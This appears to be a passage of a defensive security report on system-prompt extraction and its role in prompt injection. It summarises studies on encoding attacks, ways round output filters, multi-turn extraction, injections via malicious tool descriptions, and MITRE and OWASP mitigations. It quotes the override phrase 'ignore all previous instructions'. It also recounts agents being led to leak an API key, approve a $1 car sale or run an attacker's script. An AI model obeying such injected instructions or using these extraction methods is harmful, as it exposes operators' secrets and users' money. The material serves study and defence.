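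Better wording can help considerably. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, studied attacks that ask a model to output its system prompt in an encoded or structured form. They wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive details and kept the 46 that models consistently protected when asked directly. They then asked for the same information in formats such as YAML, which developers use for settings, and Base64, which turns data into a string of letters and digits. A model may treat such a request as a harmless formatting task.

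The researchers hardened the prompts by having a reasoning model rewrite each one before use. The new versions prohibited partial or reconstructable disclosure and put confidentiality above any other request, but did not list particular encodings. The table gives the share of prompts that leaked at least partly.

| Model | YAML, before | YAML, after | Base64, before | Base64, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
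| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 63% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 85% | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 61% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 54% | 9% | 4% |

The improvement was large for Gemini and modest for Llama, although Llama leaked slightly more often after hardening when the request replaced letters with numbers. Three other models also improved, but judging by their percentages, the researchers tested each on only about 30 prompts.

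Zheng and colleagues call their 18.4% reduction the practical upper bound on how much wording alone can protect a prompt. The results for Gemini make that doubtful, although the two studies measured different things and JustAsk is a more persistent attacker. Sahu and colleagues used one fixed request for each format, and the same model both rewrote the prompts and judged the leaks. They also don't report testing whether the hardened applications still answered ordinary questions well.

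### Why a filter on the exact words is not enough

An application can also check each reply before the user sees it. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. The filter reduced the success rate of their original attack to 0% on three models, including GPT-4.

The filter fails when the reply restates the prompt in different words. The kitchenware shop's prompt contains the sentence "Pass any refund above £50 to a member of staff." A French translation shares no five-word sequence with it, and neither does "staff handle refunds over fifty pounds", but a fraudster learns the threshold from either. An encoded reply also gets past the filter, and the attacker decodes it afterwards.

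Zhang and colleagues got around their own filter by asking models to put a symbol between words or use a simple cipher. This recovered almost nothing from Alpaca-7B, which followed such instructions poorly. It recovered an average of 35% of prompts from a Vicuna model and 68–80% from the largest Llama-2 model. Almost all the successes came from the added symbols, since none of the three models could use the cipher reliably. More capable models can disguise their output in more ways, so this filter becomes weaker as models improve. Hui and colleagues used the same idea in PLeak, for example by having the application reverse the word order.

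In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran PLeak and another automated attack against four open-weight models. A filter that removed prompt text from replies kept exact recovery to 19% or less, but the recovered prompts still had some similarity in meaning to the true ones, scoring 0.33–0.63, compared with 0.81–0.99 without a defence.

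### Stronger protection and its cost

A filter can look for statistical signs of a leak instead of exact words, and some defences remove the readable prompt altogether. Yang and colleagues compared seven defences on three open-weight models, using another model to score leakage and the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
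|---|---|---|
| Four ways of adding protective text to the prompt | 5.6–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 |
| PromptKeeper: replaces replies that look like leaks | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation: replaces the prompt with learned vectors | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| SysVec: stores the prompt as vectors inside the model | 1.1 | 4.4 |

PromptKeeper's main problem is that it often flags good answers as leaks. It relies on normal replies having similar statistical properties, but replies to open-ended questions vary widely. The two vector methods almost stopped leakage but made the application worse at its job, because they learn the prompt's effects from a limited set of examples.

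Yang and colleagues propose a compromise called AREA. It leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a short sequence of learned vectors that draws the model's attention back to the defensive instruction. They report about the same protection as the vector methods, with average usability more than 33% higher. Training these vectors requires access to the model's weights, so a shop that rents a closed model could not use AREA, though a platform operator could.

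### Detecting extraction across several turns

Attackers can spread an extraction over many harmless-looking messages. Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard to detect such attacks by analysing the whole session. It sits in front of the model and reads only the user's queries. A classifier first blocks openly suspicious queries. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one if the two are close enough in meaning, so an attacker who keeps rewording a request builds up a large cluster. Once a cluster reaches 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether it is unusually large and strongly linked. A neural network then examines the pattern of links, and if it identifies an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

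The researchers mixed queries from four kinds of attack with ordinary ones, using nine ordinary queries for every attack query. AdvGuard caught 91–100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of the ordinary ones. When they mixed attacks into real multi-turn conversations, it caught all the attack queries and wrongly flagged 1.3–3.4% of the ordinary ones. The classifier on its own caught only 69% in those conversations and wrongly flagged up to 18%. In live attacks on four open-weight models, the full system reduced exact recovery from 73–95% to 1% or less.

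A false-alarm rate of 3.4% can still mean that most alarms are false, because attacks are usually rare. If the shop's assistant received 10,000 questions and ten were extraction attempts, AdvGuard could flag about 340 legitimate questions while catching those ten, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. A false alarm from the neural network would also cut off the rest of the customer's conversation, not just one answer.

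The tests probably favour AdvGuard, too. PLeak normally develops its queries on the attacker's own model and sends the target only the finished ones. Nayan and colleagues sent every candidate query to the target, which gave AdvGuard many more related messages to detect. JustAsk needed only 2.8 turns per model on average, so most of its attacks would end long before a cluster reached 30 queries, leaving only the classifier to stop them. The researchers used only English queries and excluded attackers who divide their work among several accounts. They did not test output2prompt, which would be difficult for any query detector to catch because its queries are the same kinds of questions that ordinary customers ask.

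## Does this knowledge help prompt injection succeed, and should it be kept secret?

In its description of T0069, MITRE assumes that attackers who learn an application's internals can write better malicious prompts. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* tests this assumption by extracting system prompts with its own extraction method, ExtraHerO, and using them in injection attacks. The attacks succeeded far more often with the extracted prompts, but some of the gain probably came from a change in wording.

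### How ExtraHerO recovers a prompt

Many system prompts are now long and structured, and an attacker may see only a final answer or an action. ExtraHerO therefore starts with a template of a typical system prompt, with slots for the role, workflow, output format, tools and constraints, and fills it in stages. One model sends questions to the target. Another compares each reply with the template and describes what is missing to guide the next question. Later questions build on the parts already recovered, so they look like a natural continuation. ExtraHerO stops when the replies add almost no new words, and changes its approach when it detects signs of fabricated details.

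The researchers tested it on a chatbot with 150 system prompts, ranging from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of around 4,000. They also attacked six agents that operate a phone, browser or PC through its screen. The chatbot and the agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Scoring the results by word overlap can mislead. In one example, the original prompt tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that tells the agent to refuse all three steps scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap, while one that kept the meaning but changed the format scored 27.

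The researchers therefore added a measure of keyword recall. A language model lists the original prompt's important terms, such as function names, domain concepts and constraints, and the score is

keyword recall = keywords found in the extracted prompt ÷ keywords in the original prompt

This shows whether an attacker has obtained a name like `issue_refund`. It would not reliably catch the reversed calendar prompt, which still mentions the calendar and the meetings. ExtraHerO's average recall on the chatbot was 30.89%, so it missed most of the keywords, but the next-best method reached only 19.96%.

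### How much did the extracted prompts help?

The researchers define adversarial utility as

adversarial utility = attack success rate with the extracted prompt − attack success rate without it

On the chatbot, the attacker tried to make the model print a fixed sentence. This worked 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.67% of the time with the prompt ExtraHerO extracted. The difference, 63.34 percentage points, is the extracted prompt's adversarial utility. The researchers ran the same test with prompts from five other extraction methods.

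| Source of the extracted prompt | Keyword recall | Injection success | Adversarial utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extracted prompt | – | 13.33% | – |
| output2prompt (infers it from answers) | 0.34% | 40.67% | 27.34 points |
| PRSA (infers it from answers) | 4.79% | 52.67% | 39.34 points |
| Direct requests | 16.53% | 54.00% | 40.67 points |
| RememberTheStart (asks the model to continue the prompt) | 19.96% | 66.67% | 53.34 points |
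| T-GPS (refines a draft prompt repeatedly) | 10.38% | 70.67% | 57.34 points |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% | 63.34 points |

The paper's text gives the worst method's improvement as 6.67%, but the smallest gain in its results is 27.34 points.

A bigger problem is that the two kinds of attack used different wording. Injections without an extracted prompt told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and print the sentence. Injections with one asked the model to print the sentence to confirm that it had received the text that followed, which was the extracted prompt. The second request is much milder and doesn't openly ask the model to disobey.

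The output2prompt result suggests that the new wording mattered, because success tripled even though its prompts contained almost none of the keywords. Roughly 27 of the 63 points may have come from the wording. The split is uncertain because a prompt with no exact keywords can still describe the application's general purpose. A control with an irrelevant or false prompt in the same wording would separate the effect of the wording from that of the prompt's content, but the researchers report no such test.

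The other 36 points are better evidence that the knowledge helps. All six extraction methods used the same wording, so the differences between them must come from the inserted text. Success also broadly rose with keyword recall, although T-GPS did better than RememberTheStart despite having about half its recall.

Other experiments suggest that the uninformed attack was weak. *AgentDojo* (2024) compared several injections on GPT-4o, and a message that presented the attacker's task as important clearly beat an instruction to ignore previous instructions. In *Decision Hijacking* (2026), Wu and Lim tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions instead of writing text. When they added "ignore all previous instructions" to an otherwise identical request, the success rate fell from 2.0% to zero. Jev is very different from a chatbot, but the phrase may now make some models less likely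 to comply.

The comparison on agents is fairer. Both versions of the attack told the agent to ignore its instructions and do nothing except end its task. The informed version also named the action the agent used to end it. The researchers report that ExtraHerO's prompts greatly increased success overall but reduced it on a web agent called BrowserUse. There, they instead used a function name from the extracted prompt to make the agent open a malicious page. The function name gave the attacker a second option after the first had failed, which supports MITRE's decision to list keywords separately.

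### Would it work on newer models?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some newer models resist injection much better. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tested 12 recent models on office tasks in banking, law and consulting. Malicious instructions planted in the workspace before the task began succeeded in none of 30 attempts against GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5, but in 67% of those against GLM 5.3 Flash. The average success rate was 23%.

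A public competition gave attackers even more information. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants could see the full conversation and made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, so ExtraHerO's 76.67% is a poor guide to how often an informed attack would succeed against a current model. A persistent attacker could still get through, because every model failed sometimes.

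Adding an instruction not to reveal the system prompt cut ExtraHerO's keyword recall from 49.90% to 14.60%, though recall rose slightly for output2prompt and PRSA, from very low levels. The ExtraHerO researchers did not repeat the injection attacks with the poorer extractions, so it is unclear whether the defence would have made injection harder. Injection succeeded 40.67% of the time with output2prompt's low-recall prompts, which is a reason to doubt that the defence would have made much difference.

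### Other comparisons of informed and uninformed attackers

*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison using coding agents, which write and run code for a developer. The attacker supplies a malicious tool with an instruction hidden in its description. The agent reads the description whatever the user asks, so the attack does not depend on a particular question. A language model writes the description, tries it on a simulated agent and revises it after each failure. If the model has the agent's internal prompt, it can imitate the genuine tools and work out which safety rule caused a refusal.

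The researchers tested this method with no internal prompt, a related prompt from the internet, and the exact prompt. The simulated agents used the leaked prompts of real products and ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. The table shows how often each agent ran the attacker's command.

| Simulated agent | No internal prompt | Related public prompt | Exact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
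| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

This is the best evidence that knowing the system prompt helps an attacker, because only the attacker's information changed. An outdated or slightly different prompt worked about as well as the exact one. However, the search was short and used only two sample questions, so an attacker without the prompt might have narrowed the gap with more time.

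The benefit also depended on the model. Xie and colleagues' best descriptions succeeded 87% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet, but the average fell to 26% when the same simulated agents ran GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-pro, and to almost zero on Copilot. The descriptions worked about 50% of the time against the real products, but the researchers did not test an uninformed version on those products.

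Less detailed knowledge, such as the names of the model and the user, helps much less. In *AgentDojo*, an attack that addressed "the model" on behalf of "the user" succeeded 45.8% of the time, and using both correct names raised the rate to 47.7%. Getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%, so a wrong guess lowered the rate far more than a correct one raised it. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) found a smaller drop from a wrong name, from 12.69% to 11.1%, while correct names added 4.1 percentage points.

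*APEX-Harm* compared attackers who knew keywords from the user's task, such as a company's name, with attackers who didn't. Across four models, the average success rate was 52.5% with the keywords and 47.5% without. Each single-model rate is based on only 20 attempts, and for one model the attack was slightly less successful with the keywords.

Another comparison in the same work shows that a good method can matter more than information. Attackers who knew the user's complete request and had watched the agent work could hide instructions in a file it was likely to read, but they succeeded in 0–10% of attempts. Attackers without that information created a new file that looked relevant to the task and succeeded in 50–75%. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) likewise found that attacks on AI coding editors worked about equally well whatever the developer typed, and that their success depended on how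 convincingly the attacker framed the malicious instruction.

These studies measure different things, but the pattern makes sense because a name only makes a message sound more familiar, whereas a system prompt reveals the rules the attacker has to get around and the functions worth calling. The large gains in *QueryIPI* came from knowledge of the system prompt. An attacker can reasonably expect some benefit from an extracted prompt, but not one as large as 63 points in every application.

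Adversarial utility also leaves out attacks that need no injection, such as a £49 claim that stays under the kitchenware shop's refund threshold.

### What do MITRE and OWASP recommend?

Hiding the information seems sensible if it helps attackers. The 2026.07 release of MITRE ATLAS lists four mitigations for T0069, all meant to stop attackers from getting the information.

| Mitigation | Advice | Sub-techniques it covers |
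|---|---|---|
| AML.M0000 | Withhold prompt templates, configuration and architecture details from the public | None individually, only T0069 as a whole |
| AML.M0005 | Restrict access to stored prompts, templates and tool definitions | All three |
| AML.M0019 | Authenticate and monitor access to the live model and its configuration | Special Character Sets (.000) and System Prompt (.002) |
| AML.M0020 | Filter replies that reveal prompts, delimiters, keywords or tool names | All three |

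It is unclear why AML.M0019 leaves out System Instruction Keywords (.001), since a login requirement would also hinder a stranger looking for function names.

The list contains no advice on limiting the damage after a leak. MITRE puts that advice under other techniques: removing secrets from prompts is under Extract LLM System Prompt (T0056), and limiting an agent's permissions is under AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053). A security team that looks up only T0069 could easily conclude that secrecy is the main defence.

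OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, instead advises developers that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control (*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*). In OWASP's view, the real risk comes from putting passwords in the prompt or relying on the model to enforce permissions, not from the leak itself. Attackers can also work out many of the prompt's rules just by using the application and watching how it responds.

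OWASP recognizes that leaks can do harm. In one of its example scenarios, an attacker extracts a system prompt and then uses injection to get around its restrictions. OWASP also says that internal rules, such as a bank's transaction limits, should stay confidential. These points are consistent if developers keep confidential information out of the prompt.

The two organisations therefore disagree less than their advice suggests. MITRE lists each mitigation under the technique it hinders, so its measures against discovery concern secrecy. OWASP addresses what a developer should rely on. A shop can follow both by filtering its assistant's replies while still assuming someone will eventually read the prompt.

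### Is secrecy still worth having?

Some developers have given up secrecy, at least in part. Anthropic and xAI have published system prompts for Claude and Grok, and some coding agents have theirs in open-source code. This shows that a major product can operate with a public prompt. It is weaker evidence for a small business, because Anthropic and xAI train their own models and can build protection into them. A general assistant's prompt may also contain little that a fraudster could use, unlike one that lists refund rules.

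The best argument for secrecy is commercial, because a competitor can copy an extracted prompt at almost no cost. OWASP's advice does not solve this problem. A company can move its passwords and permissions out of the prompt, but if its product's value lies in carefully written instructions, the model still has to be able to read those instructions.

Secrecy can also slow attackers down. In the test by Xie and colleagues, the attack succeeded far less often without the internal prompt. Attackers who have to extract the prompt first must send extra queries, which the application may detect.

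But that advantage can disappear after one leak. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes public repositories that hold the prompts of Cursor, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. Xie and colleagues took their related prompts from one of these repositories, so small changes to a leaked prompt are unlikely to restore much protection.

For most applications, secrecy is worth having when it is easy to maintain. Restricting access to configuration files, for example, takes little effort and also protects other information. Defences that make the assistant's answers worse are harder to justify, unless the prompt itself is commercially valuable.

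### Which controls still work after a leak?

**Keeping credentials away from the model.** Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code in a system prompt and told the model never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the code from 363 models and succeeded with 296. The researchers had not finished testing 50 of the other 67 and had discarded 17, so those models did not necessarily resist. A model might guard a real password more carefully than a meaningless code. However, the researchers counted a single disclosure as a success, and one disclosure is enough to compromise a password.

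The shop's code needs a key to its payment provider to issue refunds, but the model does not, so the key can stay in the code that runs `issue_refund`. Even the complete system prompt then does not reveal it. The key must also be out of reach of the model's tools. In AML.CS0067, a case in MITRE ATLAS, researchers studied Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on GitHub. They found that its file-reading tool worked outside the protected environment that applied to other commands. A malicious prompt then made the agent read an API key and print it without its usual prefix, so GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise it. The key was never in the system prompt, and the researchers knew where to look because they knew how the tools worked.

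If the £50 limit exists only in the system prompt, an injection can make the model ignore it. If the code behind `issue_refund` rejects larger amounts without staff approval, the model cannot override the limit, whatever the attacker knows. The code would also need to check the order and count earlier refunds, because otherwise a customer could claim £49 repeatedly. OWASP recommends this kind of control because code applies the same rule every time and an auditor can check it.

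An attacker may not need inside knowledge when such checks are missing. Serpa and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which a customer told a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with everything, and the chatbot accepted an offer of $1 for a new Tahoe.

**Limiting the available tools.** A function name is of little use to an attacker if the agent cannot call the function. *AgentDojo* tested a defence in which the model chose its tools before reading any untrusted content and could not use any others afterwards. An agent that only had to summarise emails, for instance, could not send one. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defence does not help when the agent cannot plan its tools in advance, or when the legitimate task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the test cases. OWASP suggests dividing such work among several agents, each with only the permissions it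 needs.

Under T0053, MITRE ATLAS also recommends requiring user approval for tool calls and blocking automatic calls while untrusted data is in the model's input. Such limits outside the model matter even when the model resists injection well. In *APEX-Harm*, GPT-6 Astra ignored every malicious instruction planted in the workspace, but when a user asked it to run a script that an attacker had secretly replaced, it carried out the attack in 80–100% of attempts.
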